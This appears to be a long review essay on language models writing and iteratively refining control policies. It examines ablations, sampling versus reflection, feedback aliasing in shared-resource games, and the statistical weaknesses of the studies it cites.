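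In principle, a model can work out the direction of the torque's effect from the sensor data, because the log lists the torque at each step and the angular velocity before and after it. This is easy on CartPole, where each push changes the pole's angular velocity by an obvious amount, although Qwen2.5 still had trouble telling left from right there. It is harder on Pendulum, because gravity also changes the angular velocity. In the standard simulation, full torque changes it by 0.3 in one step, while gravity changes it by up to 0.75 when the bar is horizontal. The angular velocity can therefore fall after a positive torque, which can lead a model to conclude that positive torque has a negative effect. To get the sign right, the model has to compare steps with similar bar angles and different torques, or subtract gravity's effect.

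Carvalho and Nolfi ran the refinement loop with gpt-oss:20b on the original description and on a more accurate one, which added a sentence stating which way positive and negative torque turn the pendulum. The results were substantially better with the added sentence, even though the loop provided scores, sensor data and earlier strategies in both cases. This suggests that refinement did not fully make up for the omission in the original description.

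Some of the gain may have other causes, because the revised description also removed ambiguities and added other relevant details. The experiment therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the sign. A model could also misinterpret the position readings, which are the x and y coordinates of the bar's free end. Here x is the cosine of the angle from upright, so x is the height and y is the sideways position. A model that follows the usual convention and takes y as the height would treat the bar as rotated by 90 degrees. A log could also show which axis is which, and a sentence in the prompt would make it clear.

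This result is for a small model, gpt-oss:20b. With the original description, gpt-oss:120b still reached −190.31, so a stronger model can apparently succeed without the missing fact. It may have inferred the sign from the log, or it may have tried the opposite sign at some point and kept it when the score jumped. Either way, the fact was easy to supply, and the loop did a poor job of making up for its absence with gpt-oss:20b.

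### What the ablations can isolate

The same small model and the same task served for the ablations. Carvalho and Nolfi took the following out of the refinement prompt, one condition at a time:

- everything about the past, by dropping prompt 4 altogether;
- the sensor data, leaving the strategies and their scores;
- the previous strategy and its score;
- the best strategy so far and its score.

Two further conditions kept only the current strategy with its results, or only the best strategy with its score.

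Without prompt 4, every round starts again from the task description, so the model writes a series of zero-shot policies, and the best one counts. Comparing this condition with the full loop tests whether feedback helps more than repeated attempts alone. Removing only the sensor data tests whether the model benefits from seeing what happened or can do as well with just its old rules and their scores.

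These ablations started from the more accurate prompt, so the model had the torque sign in every condition. Comparing results with and without sensor data therefore measures what the data adds when the description is good, but can't show that the data fills a gap in a bad one. To test that, Carvalho and Nolfi would also need to remove the sensor data under the original description. If the claim about incomplete descriptions is right, the loss should be greater there.

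The study again measures the return in each of these conditions. If the return falls when the model no longer sees its best strategy, that could be because the model needed the old program to work out which rule was at fault, or only because it needed something good to copy from. With ten runs per condition, small differences are also hard to tell from chance.

### The effect of reporting the best round

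All the "best" figures above come from the highest-scoring round of each run. This is the right number for an engineer who wants a working controller, because she can keep the best program and discard the rest. But it overstates how well the method refines policies. The best score in a run can never be lower than the first, however bad the revisions are, and a run with up to 100 rounds has many chances to produce one good policy. Luck also affects scores on tasks like Pendulum, where the starting angle is random and can be anywhere in the circle, according to the Farama Foundation. The same policy scores better on a batch of episodes that happens to start with the pendulum near the top.

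*Code-driven planning in grid worlds with large language models* reports scores for six models after each round of refining their programs. On GRASP, a task scored by the energy an agent collects, Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from −0.52 to 3.22 by the third refinement. Claude 3.7 Sonnet peaked at 2.78 after two refinements and then declined slightly. DeepSeek-R1 started at 1.85 and fell to 1.59. A table of only first and best rounds would hide that fall and show DeepSeek-R1 holding steady or improving.

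A best score leaves out the rounds that matter for studying maladaptive rules. In the published run, the model added a harmful rule. In other runs, it may have removed a similar rule after one round or kept it for thirty, and only the sequence of policies would show which.

Selection is also part of the loop. Prompt 4 includes the best strategy so far, if the run has produced one, so the model can return to it after a bad revision. The run can therefore recover from a harmful rule even if the model never identifies that rule. This is a good safeguard, but it makes a high best score even weaker evidence that the model diagnosed the problem.

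### Rewards measured, rule removal claimed

Carvalho and Nolfi measured returns, and by that measure their method works well on most of these tasks. They also make a claim about the contents of the policies, that the method identifies and eliminates maladaptive rules caused by an incomplete description, reasoning errors or hallucinations. They ran an experiment on the incomplete description, and the loop did worse than a better prompt. For reasoning errors and hallucinations, they have no comparable test, only rising scores and the published extracts.

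Carvalho and Nolfi found errors in every replication, so the presence of errors doesn't separate the good runs from the bad. How many errors each run had, how many became rules, and how long those rules lasted matter more, but Carvalho and Nolfi do not count hallucinated rules or follow them from round to round. They also say that the models reached optimal policies despite the errors, which is too strong for the whole study, given Qwen2.5's three incomplete runs on CartPole\*1 and its results on Pendulum.

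For future work, they suggest having a second model criticise the first one's strategies. A higher return alone would not show that the critic's diagnosis was right, because a wrong diagnosis can also raise the score, as happened with Qwen2.5's reflections on its own strategies.

The count would not need new experiments, because the logs and policies from every run are public. Someone could label each rule by its likely origin and test it by deleting it. Qwen2.5 on CartPole\*1 would be a good place to start. Seven runs reached 500 and three did not, although all ten used the same model, prompts and temperature. A reader could check whether the three that failed started with worse rules or only kept bad rules longer.

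## Grid worlds with unexplained cells: reflection or repeated sampling?

Pendulum is a well-known task, and its description left out the torque sign. Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill (2026), in *When are LLMs Sufficient Policy Optimizers for Sequential RL Tasks?*, left out much more. They showed Google's Gemini 3 Pro the number in every cell of five small grid worlds, but not what any of the numbers meant. The grid worlds were randomly generated, so the model couldn't have memorised them. It wrote a near-optimal policy for three of them before seeing any results, but never reached one for the other two, even with feedback.

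### Ten policies per round

Their method, PromptPO (short for Prompted Policy Optimization), is a refinement loop in which the model writes ten policies per round instead of one:

1. The model reads Python descriptions of what the agent observes, what it can do and how it earns reward. They omit the transition dynamics, which are the rules for what happens after each action.
2. The model writes a feedback function that reduces the record of an episode to a few statistics, such as sums, minima and averages.
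3. The model writes ten policies from the same prompt. They differ because it chooses its words partly at random.
4. The simulator runs all ten. Only the policy with the highest average return goes back to the model, along with its results.
5. The model writes a reflection of three or four sentences, then ten new policies. Its prompt now includes the best policy and the reflection from every earlier round.

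The reflection must first compare the latest returns with earlier ones, then briefly relate the result to the goal of maximising reward. The prompt doesn't require the model to identify which rule was at fault. The model sees statistics instead of a step-by-step log because Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill suspect that current models would struggle to reason over hundreds or thousands of steps. This worry is reasonable, since Qwen2.5 misread many of the 20 steps it saw in the pole-balancing run, but statistics leave out details that a diagnosis may need.

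### Comparison with reinforcement learning

Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill compared PromptPO with standard reinforcement-learning algorithms on 19 environments, each time using the algorithm that did best there. PromptPO did at least as well on 15:

| Environments | Number | PromptPO equal or better |
|---|---|---|
| NoiseWorld (the random grid worlds) | 5 | 5 |
| Point Maze | 1 | 1 |
| Meta-World (robot-arm tasks) | 4 | 4 |
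| MuJoCo (simulated bodies and joints) | 6 | 2 |
| Pandemic rules, insulin doses, motorway traffic | 3 | 3 |

The 15 include two grid worlds that neither method solved, which count as ties.

On 11 of the 19, PromptPO also needed less than a tenth as many simulated steps. That count excludes the cost of running Gemini. The comparison is also between a model trained on much of the internet and networks that start from random weights. Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill chose this unequal comparison deliberately, because someone with a control problem can use either. Each result is an average of only three runs.

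All four losses were on MuJoCo tasks (Hopper, Ant, Half-Cheetah and Inverted Pendulum), where a policy sets the torque at each joint. In Meta-World, a policy sets how far the robot's hand moves, which is much easier to reason about in words. Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill attribute the losses to the need for fine-grained control. They also found that on every robotics task the model wrote a proportional controller, which pushes harder the further something is from its target, and then spent the later rounds tuning its numbers. If that is the wrong kind of program for making a simulated ant walk, tuning won't fix it.

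*HuGo* (2026), on policies for humanoid robots, also reports that refinement edits a policy locally and rarely replaces its starting logic. The system therefore runs the whole loop several times, each from a new zero-shot policy, and keeps the best result.

### Three boards that needed no revision

A NoiseWorld board is a 10-by-10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and has 100 moves to reach the bottom right. Each move costs 1 point and the goal pays 1,000, so the best possible return on an open board is about 982, after 18 moves. The first three boards have these cells:

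| Number | What the cell does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing special |
| 1 | Wall |
| 2 | A move out works with probability p; otherwise the agent stays put |
| 3 | A move out works with probability p; otherwise the agent goes back to the start |
| 4 | Ends the episode and costs 1,000 points |

The policy observes the agent's position and the numbers on the board, but the prompt contains nothing like the right-hand column.

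On all three boards, the best policy came from the first batch of ten, so reflection did not improve the result. Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill attribute this to the breadth of the sampling. Each of the ten policies is based on a different set of guesses about the cells, and the simulator shows which set works best.

The policies were also unusually capable. At every step, they planned a route with a standard algorithm, such as Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm, using the results of earlier moves. If the agent has tried to leave cells numbered 2 ten times and succeeded five times, the policy can estimate that leaving one takes two moves on average and look for a route around them. The model had no results when it wrote the first batch of policies, so these estimates must have come from the moves each policy made as it ran.

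This repairs an incomplete description in a different way. The model had no information about what a 2 does, but it wrote a program that could determine this, so nobody had to rewrite a rule.

An agent that learns while running can step on a 2 and use what it learns a moment later. Stepping on a 4 ends the episode, so the agent can use that lesson only if the program keeps its notes between episodes. Sampling helps more with cells like the 4, since one of the ten policies may happen to avoid unfamiliar numbers.

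Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill don't measure how much reflection and repeated sampling each contributed. They tried five and twenty policies per round. Five gave worse final results across their environments, and twenty used more simulated steps. But they kept the number of rounds fixed, so a loop with five policies per round also made half as many attempts in total as a loop with ten.

### A maze where feedback helped, and a map from memory

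In Point Maze, the policy pushes a ball through a maze by choosing a force at each step. It earns 1 point if the ball reaches the goal within 800 steps and 0 otherwise. As on Mountain Car, a policy that almost reaches the goal scores the same as one that never moves. The model's own feedback function can provide the missing information, for example by recording how close the ball came to the goal.

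This time the first batch didn't contain the best policy, and returns improved over later rounds. Feedback probably helped, but each later round also added ten more attempts. Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill don't report how well the same number of policies would have done if all of them had been written from the original prompt.

The researchers had to draw a new maze for this experiment because Gemini reproduced the standard maze's layout from the public documentation, although it had no internet access. A policy with the map built in doesn't need to explore, but its score alone would make it look as if it had explored very well. The researchers found the problem by reading the generated policies with a language model's help. Most of the other environments are public too, and prior knowledge may well have helped there in ways that are harder to spot than a copied map.

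### Two cells in the right order

Boards 4 and 5 each have two more cells, numbered 5 and 6. The agent receives a bonus at the goal only if it has visited the 5 and then the 6. Otherwise, reaching the goal just ends the episode. Neither PromptPO nor reinforcement learning found a near-optimal policy on either board.

The scores here reward the wrong behavior. A policy that walks straight to the goal in 18 moves gets about −18, while one that visits the 6, then the 5, then the goal might take 30 moves and get −30. PromptPO keeps the policy with the highest return, so it keeps the direct walk to a worthless goal over a detour that came close to the answer. A policy that explores other cells scores higher only if it gets the whole sequence right.

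A return of −18 is still a clue if the model predicts a reward of 1,000 for reaching the goal. An experienced video game player might notice that the board has exactly one 5 and one 6 and suspect that they work like keys. The agent can visit neither cell, only one, or both in either order, so a single batch of ten policies could cover all five possibilities. The loop had enough attempts to find the right one, but evidently no policy tried it.

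Describing the two cells in the prompt solved the problem. The added text explains two flags that follow the board in the agent's observation. One becomes 1 when the agent has visited the first special cell, and the other becomes 1 when it has then visited the second. The text calls this an "ordered pair of milestones". With this addition, PromptPO reached near-optimal performance on board 5. (The text numbers the cells 6 and 7 instead of 5 and 6, which apparently did no harm.)

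### When feedback can reveal a missing rule

At least two versions of board 4 fit the original prompt. In version A, the goal never gives a reward. In version B, it gives one after a visit to the 5 and then the 6. Any policy that doesn't make those two visits in order before reaching the goal gets the same results in both versions. If the loop runs only policies like this, the results contain no evidence for B over A, and the model could reason about them perfectly without finding the rule.

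Feedback can repair an omission only if the loop runs at least one policy whose results depend on the missing fact. On Pendulum, the results of any policy that applies torque depend on the torque's sign, so evidence about the sign was available from the start. On boards 4 and 5, there was no evidence for the rule until a policy followed it.

The model also has to receive the evidence, but PromptPO passes on only the best policy's results. If one of the ten policies steps on a 4, it loses 1,000 points and another policy scores best that round, so the model isn't given the result that shows what a 4 does.

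Finally, the model has to use what it sees, and it often doesn't. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, studied agents that could come across complete solutions to their tasks. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, agents found the solution in 79–81% of runs but used it in only 37–50%. On AppWorld, agents found documentation of a command that returns the full solution in more than 90% of attempts, but used the command in fewer than 7%. Some models may have avoided the solutions because using them looked like cheating, so these figures could overstate how often a model would ignore a legitimate clue.

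Asking a model for hypotheses about hidden rules seems to help. Chen, Lu and Luo (2026), in *Test-Time Deep Thinking to Explore Implicit Rules*, found that agents facing unstated rules kept repeating failed attempts. They added a second model that reads the history and infers what the rules might be, and performance on five text-based tasks rose by 14 to 19 points on average. But they trained this second model, so the gain doesn't show what a frozen model would achieve with a better prompt.

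An agent that writes a mistaken belief into its policy as a rule can also stop running the experiments that would correct it. In one case from *Learn2Play Bench* (2026), an agent running Claude Opus 5 played a game about fusing gems. After one failed fusion, it wrote "never combine tier-3 gems", treated its list of recipes as complete, and kept repeating a plan that scored 426.

### Forty fresh starts against a few longer runs

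The NoiseWorld results suggest that repeated sampling is enough, but results from a steel-rolling task suggest otherwise. In *From Language Models to Control Policies*, Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro write policies for hot rolling, in which a mill squeezes a heated steel slab thinner over up to 25 passes. For each pass, the policy chooses how much thickness to remove, how long to wait beforehand and how fast to roll. The reward depends on the steel's final temperature and grain size, and on efficiency.

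In each iteration, the model proposes three strategies, chooses one and writes the program. A simulator then runs it on eight orders and returns a breakdown of the reward for each. Siboni and colleagues collected 52 runs with 730 iterations in total and asked whether it is best to use a fixed number of iterations to start afresh every time, to revise one policy for a long while, or to do something in between.

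They didn't need a new experiment for every split. Suppose that a run of ten iterations has a 50% chance of producing a policy that scores above 40. Two such runs then have a 75% chance, since both must fail for the pair to fail:

1 − (1 − 0.5)² = 0.75

With chances estimated from the 52 runs, the same calculation gives the expected best score for any mixture of run lengths.

With a total of 40 iterations, 40 fresh starts gave an expected best score of 36.4, and the best mixture gave 45.4. A simple policy that the researchers wrote by hand scored 41.0, so on this estimate repeated sampling would not have matched it. The best mixtures consisted mostly of runs of 10 or 20 iterations. With a total of 20 iterations, two runs of 10 and one run of 20 scored almost the same, at 40.8 and 40.6. Runs of 30 did somewhat worse for the same total number of iterations.

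Early stopping could have distorted these figures, because 35 runs ended before their planned length, often when they were going badly. But the gap was just as large among the 17 runs that finished (36.2 against 47.2).

The figure for fresh starts may still be too low. It is based on the first iterations of those 52 runs, so it excludes the possibility of a first attempt better than any of them. In a separate series of 15 runs, one run's first working program scored 50.0, far above the 36.4 estimated for 40 fresh starts. If such lucky starts occur even once in a hundred attempts, sampling is a better strategy than the estimate suggests.

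Siboni and colleagues also point out that in 14 of those 15 runs the best policy came after the first one, which they take as showing that refinement is essential. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the same pattern would be likely if every iteration were an independent attempt. The first policy would then be the best only one time in five in a run of five iterations, and one time in forty in a run of forty. Given the lengths of the 15 runs, chance alone would put the best policy after the first in about 13 of them on average, and in 14 or more about a third of the time. The comparison at equal budgets is much better evidence for refinement.

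We can't tell which part of refinement helps, because Siboni and colleagues didn't test removing any of the earlier programs, scores, breakdowns or model commentary that later iterations could draw on. The model could also read the simulator's source code throughout. They print the model's commentary from one run, in which the revisions had mixed results. After a first score of 23.5, the model diagnosed a "catastrophic temperature failure", but the policy it wrote to fix this scored 23.3. Later revisions raised the score to 33.8, then a "radical departure" scored 16.6, and a hybrid of the two approaches scored 38.0.

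The best program, which scored 55.5, still contained a harmful rule. When the remaining thickness was just more than the mill could remove in one pass, the program could select a pass of half a millimetre. The simulator ignores any pass below one millimetre, so nothing changed, and the program repeated the selection until the episode ended. This happened on 5 of 42 unusual orders that Siboni and colleagues tried afterwards. In one of them, the slab missed the condition for a final pass by 0.000015 millimetres. The score from the eight orders used in the search did not reveal the problem to the model, just as the results on boards 4 and 5 did not reveal the keys.

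### What seeing the runs adds

Abu Hara, Murarri and Zito (2026), in *Reflective Prompted Policy Optimization*, did take a loop apart, at a fixed budget of 200 model calls and 4,000 episodes. They used gpt-oss:20b, the small model from Carvalho and Nolfi's ablations. It didn't write code. It chose the numbers in a simple formula or a table of actions, first from a list of earlier attempts and scores, and then again after seeing how its choice behaved. These are the average scores across all rounds on three of their ten tasks:

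| Version | Maze | CartPole | Inverted Pendulum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier scores only, better of two proposals | −1.10 | 337.72 | 466.08 |
| Earlier scores and task description, no record of a run | 0.68 | 418.23 | 126.63 |
| Sees one run, always accepts the revision | 0.74 | 377.65 | 141.41 |
| Sees one run, keeps the better policy | 0.77 | 416.15 | 380.19 |
| Full method | 0.83 | 474.67 | 756.08 |

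In the full method, the model sees a typical run and statistics for all 20, and is told to leave good policies mostly alone. This method had the highest average of the five on all ten tasks.

The first row understates what more sampling could do, because its prompt describes the task only as maximising a mathematical function and doesn't mention a maze or a pole. On Maze, most of the improvement came from adding the task description, without showing any runs. On Inverted Pendulum, the description didn't help, and the big gain came from showing the model runs in the right form and keeping the better policy.

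Much of the improvement came from selection, which prevents a bad revision from replacing a good policy. The third and fourth rows use the same evidence and differ only in whether they have this protection. Without it, 34% of revisions on CartPole lowered the score.

Many bad revisions came from giving too much weight to one failure. In another version, the prompt included the best, middle and worst of 20 runs. The model made CartPole policies worse 304 times out of 1,000, and in 233 of those cases its explanation cited a worst run that was atypical. One policy averaged 497.30 out of 500 until the model changed five numbers to fix its weakest run, and the average fell to 9.55. Since the model has to write the new numbers before the explanation, the explanation may not be the real reason for the change. But the revisions did become smaller and safer when Abu Hara and colleagues replaced the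 worst run with statistics, although 13.7% of them still did harm.

Seeing earlier programs can help a model even without any diagnosis. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, compared elaborate program-search systems with two simple methods at equal budgets. One method samples programs independently and keeps the best. The other also shows the model a random selection of earlier programs that ran. On nine mathematical problems, independent sampling matched or beat an elaborate system called ShinkaEvolve on four, and showing earlier programs did so on six. In ten machine-learning competitions, independent sampling matched or beat a system built for such competitions in two, and showing earlier programs did so in six.

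How much revision helps varies widely between tasks. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models* (2026) revises what a learning agent observes and how it earns reward, not its policy. On a hard grid world, 30 independent designs led to an average success rate of 0.8%, while the best design from repeated revision reached 76%. In *HeuriGym* (2025), which tests programs for optimisation problems, more feedback rounds barely changed the overall score, which was 0.625 with one round, 0.626 with five and 0.617 with ten. Trying more programs in each round did improve the results.

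How well the model knows the material may be part of the explanation. *Prior Knowledge or Search?* (2026) found that sequential feedback worked better than parallel sampling at the same budget when models optimised code for particular hardware. But feedback guided the model well only in a programming language it knew thoroughly, and made its output less stable in an unfamiliar one. If the same is true of policies, refinement may be least reliable when a model's first guesses are worst.

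None of these experiments isolates the effect of the written reflection. That would require comparing two loops with the same earlier programs, scores and records of runs, where the model writes an analysis before the new policy in one and writes only the new policy in the other.

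## Shared-resource games: when one score hides opposite faults

On boards 4 and 5 of NoiseWorld, the runs contained no evidence of the missing rule. In other tasks the runs contain plenty of evidence, but the loop loses most of it by reducing each episode to one number. One result is what Gallego calls feedback aliasing, where different faults get the same score, so the score doesn't show which way to correct. For example, the heater policy's return of 420 could mean it ran too hot or too cold.

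Gallego studied two games in which ten agents share a supply of apples. Language models wrote the agents' program and revised it three times. In some runs the feedback was only the average return, and in others it also included four measures of how the group was doing.

### Ten agents, one program

Both games come from research on social dilemmas, where each player gains by acting selfishly but everyone loses if all of them do. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017) introduced Gathering, in which players collect apples worth 1 point each on a grid. In Gallego's version, an apple grows back after 25 steps. Players can also fire a beam, and two hits remove a rival for 25 steps. Firing earns no points, but removing a rival leaves more apples for the shooter.

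Cleanup, a game from *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018), has an orchard and a river. Waste builds up in the river and slows the growth of apples, and above a certain level none grow. In Gallego's version, an agent loses 1 point each time it uses the cleaning beam, while the apples that grow as a result can be eaten by others. Agents can also fire a separate penalty beam. The agent that fires it loses 1 point, and any agent it hits loses 50 points and is removed for 25 steps.

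All ten agents run the same Python program for 1,000 steps. The program receives the agent's number, so it can assign different jobs, such as cleaning for agents 0 to 2. But no agent can decide to be selfish, because one author writes the rules for all ten. Gallego (2026) acknowledges in *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* that this turns the dilemma into a scheduling problem. In Cleanup, the program has to set how many agents clean, and when.

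*Cooperation and Exploitation in LLM Policy Synthesis for Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Gallego, 2026) requires the model to explain its reasoning before it writes new code at each revision. The loop returns the last program even if an earlier one scored higher, so a good final score can't come from keeping the best of several attempts.

### The four measures

Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) introduced the measures in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* because they thought no single number could adequately describe such a group.

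- *Efficiency* is the number of points that all the agents together earn per step.
- *Equality* is 1 when every agent has the same return, and falls as the returns move apart.
- *Sustainability* is the average step at which agents earn points. It is about 500 if they pick apples at a steady rate throughout, and much lower if the apples run out early.
- *Peace* is the average number of agents in play at each step, which is ten if nobody ever gets knocked out.

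With N agents, H steps and a return of R_i for agent i, the formulas for efficiency and equality are:

U = (R₁ + … + R_N) / H

E = 1 − (sum of |R_i − R_j| over all i and j) / (2N × (R₁ + … + R_N))

If two agents have returns of 300 and 100, their difference of 200 is counted once in each order, so the differences add up to 400. Dividing this sum by 2 × 2 × 400 gives 0.25, so equality is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75.

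The equality formula is based on the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of income inequality. When some returns are negative, as they often are in Cleanup, large gains and losses can nearly cancel out. The total is then close to zero, and equality can fall far below zero. The lowest value among the zero-shot policies was −15.9.

The reward-only prompt contains the previous program and the average return per agent. The richer prompt adds the four measures and a short definition of each. Both include the instruction to maximise the average return, so the measures add information without changing the goal.

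Efficiency adds no information beyond the average return, because with ten agents and 1,000 steps it is always that average divided by 100. If the richer numbers help the model, it must be because of equality, sustainability or peace.

### Scores with and without the extra measures

The table gives average efficiency, with the lowest and highest values in brackets. Gallego ran each refined setting three times and tested every program on five random starting states.

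| Game and model | Zero-shot | Reward only | Reward and social measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleanup, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1.01 (−7.90 to 0.93) | 1.14 (1.04 to 1.32) | 1.37 (1.16 to 1.73) |
| Cleanup, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.45 (−2.32 to 1.28) | 1.79 (1.16 to 2.57) | 2.75 (1.44 to 3.49) |
| Gathering, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.85 (1.52 to 2.02) | 3.47 (3.39 to 3.56) | 3.53 (1.60 to 4.58) |
| Gathering, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.71 (1.90 to 4.46) | 4.58 (4.48 to 4.63) | 4.59 (4.50 to 4.65) |

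Revision helped a great deal, even when the reward was the only feedback. In six of the eight refined settings, the lowest score was higher than the best zero-shot score for the same model and game. Sampling a few more zero-shot policies would not easily explain that result, so these games are better evidence than the first three NoiseWorld boards that refinement does more than repeated sampling.

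With the richer feedback, average efficiency in Cleanup was 20% higher for Sonnet and 54% higher for Gemini. Gemini's average equality also rose, from 0.13 to 0.54. In Gathering, the two kinds of feedback produced almost equal results. Gallego attributes this to Gathering being a simpler problem, since the agents only have to avoid competing for the same apples. In Cleanup, a program can go wrong in two opposite directions.

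### The same total from opposite faults

In an invented example, each cleaner fires the cleaning beam 150 times and picks up 50 apples, for a return of −100. The other agents only collect apples.

| | Too few cleaners | Too many cleaners |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaners | 1 | 7 |
| Return of each collector | 100 | 500 |
| Total return | 800 | 800 |
| Average return | 80 | 80 |
| Equality | 0.78 | −0.58 |
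| Sustainability | 200 | 500 |
| What would help | More cleaning | Less cleaning |

With one cleaner, the river fills with waste and the apples stop growing around step 400. With seven, apples grow throughout the episode, but some of the cleaners would earn more by picking apples. The average of 80 alone doesn't show the model whether to add cleaners or remove them.

Sustainability distinguishes the two faults. A value of 200 means the apples ran out early, which points to a dirty river. Equality also differs here, but it is harder to interpret because, if the agents took turns cleaning, it would be close to 1 with either too few or too many cleaners.

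Gallego's results include extreme cases of both faults. A hand-written program that collects apples and never cleans had an efficiency of 0.10 and a sustainability of 16.4, so it took the first apples and then found almost none. In the follow-up study, Gemma 4, a smaller open-weight model, began with a program that cleaned constantly and collected nothing. Every agent lost 1,000 points, which gives an efficiency of −10.0 and a perfect equality score of 1.00.

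A real case of aliasing comes from Perolat and colleagues, who trained neural networks on a similar apple game. At first the agents moved at random and collected plenty of apples. As they became better at collecting, they depleted the supply, and the harvest fell by more than half. Then they learned to knock each other out of the game, which left fewer agents collecting and let the apples recover. Efficiency returned to slightly above its original level, so by that measure the agents that had learned to fight looked much like the harmless beginners, even though the peace score had fallen steadily.

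### Other ways to find the direction

Nie, Kolobov and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Directional Feedback for LLM-based Optimizers*, classify feedback by whether it indicates a direction for improvement. "This coffee is too hot" indicates one. "The temperature isn't right" identifies what to change but not which way, and a bare rating indicates neither. They tested models on mathematical functions for which the best direction is known, and found that the models were especially good at improving their answers when the feedback was directional. A model that understands the game can infer from a sustainability of 200 that it should clean more, even though the number alone gives no direction.

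Nie and colleagues also suggest that a model might infer a direction by comparing earlier attempts and their scores. If the average score was 80 with one cleaner and 200 with three, more cleaning would probably help. But Gallego's reward-only prompt contains only the latest program and its score, so the model can't make this comparison. Part of the aliasing therefore comes from the missing history, and including one earlier program with its score might remove much of it without any social measures.

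### How the programs changed

Gallego supports the aliasing account with programs from representative runs. In Cleanup, he says, the reward-only program gives fixed cleaning roles to a few agents, while the program written with richer feedback has a schedule that follows pollution. The printed rules differ less than this suggests. These are the numbers of cleaners they assign:

| Share of the river with waste | Reward only | Richer feedback |
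|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 1 |
| 30% | 2 | 2 |
| 50% | 4 | 3 |
| 70% | 4 | 5 |
| 90% | 4 | 7 |

Both programs add cleaners as the river gets dirtier. The reward-only program gives agents 0, 5, 1 and 6 their own thresholds, from 15% to 45%, and the other six agents never clean. The main difference is that the reward-only program can't send a fifth cleaner when the river is very dirty, which is when apples stop growing.

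Neither program divides the work fairly. The one written with richer feedback always sends the lowest-numbered agents to clean first, even though the model could see an equality score. If any of the measures guided this program, it was probably sustainability.

The programs also aim differently. The reward-only cleaner turns to the best direction from where it stands, while the other program searches a 9-by-9 area for the position and direction that would remove the most waste. This difference could account for much of the gain. Since none of the four measures contains information about aim, the model may simply have written a better program that time.

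In Gathering, the richer-feedback program assigns each apple to the agent with the shortest walk to it, and no agent fires. The reward-only program divides the map into vertical strips but also has rules for shooting at opponents and chasing wounded ones. Since every opponent runs the same program, these rules waste moves and knock out agents that would have added to the average. These maladaptive rules survived in a program that Gallego chose as representative of reward-only feedback. A peace score below ten would have drawn attention to them.

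### Three runs per setting

The evidence that richer feedback helps in Cleanup comes from very few runs. If the brackets in the results table give the lowest and highest of three runs, Gemini scored 1.16, 1.64 and 2.57 with the reward alone, and 1.44, 3.32 and 3.49 with the measures added. There are 20 ways to divide these six scores into two groups of three, and 3 of them favour the second group by at least this much. Sonnet's ranges overlap too. Both models scored higher with the richer feedback, which is encouraging, but chance could easily produce gaps this large.

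By the same calculation, Sonnet's three Gathering runs with richer feedback scored about 1.60, 4.41 and 4.58. Two of them beat every reward-only run, and the third did worse than the average zero-shot policy. That poor run pulls the average down to 3.53, close to the reward-only average of 3.47, so comparing only the averages hides the gains in the other two runs.

Gallego's follow-up is another reason for caution. It used the richer feedback as its starting point and tested it again in Cleanup, where Gemini averaged 1.93 and Sonnet 0.86, down from 2.75 and 1.37 in the first study. Reward-only feedback had produced averages of 1.79 and 1.14 in that first study, so Gemini's new average is only slightly higher than its old reward-only result, and Sonnet's is lower. The follow-up didn't repeat the reward-only condition, so it's uncertain how much the richer feedback helps, or whether it helps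 at all.

### An explanation without its own test

The aliasing account is an inference from the scores and the programs. Gallego didn't test whether models correct in the wrong direction more often when they see only the reward.

Such an experiment would be fairly simple. Researchers would take two programs with the same average return, one with too few cleaners and one with too many. They would show each to the model many times, with and without the social measures, and count how often the next program changes the amount of cleaning in the right direction. A third version of the prompt should include the definitions of the measures but not their values, because words like "sustainability" might be enough to lead a model to protect the river.

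Gallego proposes testing partial feedback, such as efficiency without equality. We would learn little from that combination, because efficiency is the average return on another scale. Sustainability alone would be a much better choice.

Studies in other areas have used stronger controls. In *SignalClaw* (2026), a model revised rules for traffic lights. Performance improved by 47.3% when the prompt included an analysis of the traffic, by 26.8% when it included only the best rule so far and its results, and by 21.5% when it suggested a direction picked at random. The result with random suggestions rules out the explanation that any specific-sounding advice would have helped.

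The same study nearly isolates the effect of writing an explanation. When the model wrote only code, without a description of its strategy and guidance, the improvement was 39.9%. But in that version the model also saw the earlier program without its description, so the difference could come from reading explanations as well as from writing them. Describing a strategy is also different from reflecting on what went wrong.

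*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) studied models that rewrite the reward function for a learning agent. When the models received only the performance numbers and a request for something better, their revised functions did about as well on the hard tasks as a single first attempt. Revisions based on a full diagnosis of the failure did better. The study also tested a prompt that listed common failures but left out the diagnosis of the current one, a kind of comparison that Gallego's experiments lack.

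The benefit of adding written comments to a score can be small. *JET* (2026) used a model-based judge to improve agent programs, and tested it with and without written comments while keeping its scoring the same. The average reward on new tasks was 0.687 with the comments and 0.661 without them. Scores may be less ambiguous on those tasks than in shared-resource games, or the comments may often repeat what the model could work out from the program.

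Aliasing is fairly common outside games too. *Agentic Reverse Engineering* (2026), which reconstructs programs from input-output examples, shows the model a few specific failures because programs with similar accuracy can fail for very different reasons.

### Letting an agent redesign the feedback

In Gallego's follow-up, from May 2026, another model designed the loop. Claude Opus 4.6, working as a coding agent, could edit the prompt, the feedback, the helper functions and the number of revisions. After each edit, the loop produced new policies, which were scored on a separate set of episodes. The agent kept the edit only if the score rose. In 12 runs it tried 93 edits and kept 47.

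These are the average efficiencies in Cleanup, including those for GEPA, a method that rewrites the prompt instead of the program:

| Method | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written loop with social measures | 1.93 | 0.86 |
| GEPA | 1.34 | 1.04 |
| Loop redesigned by the agent | 3.20 | 3.12 |

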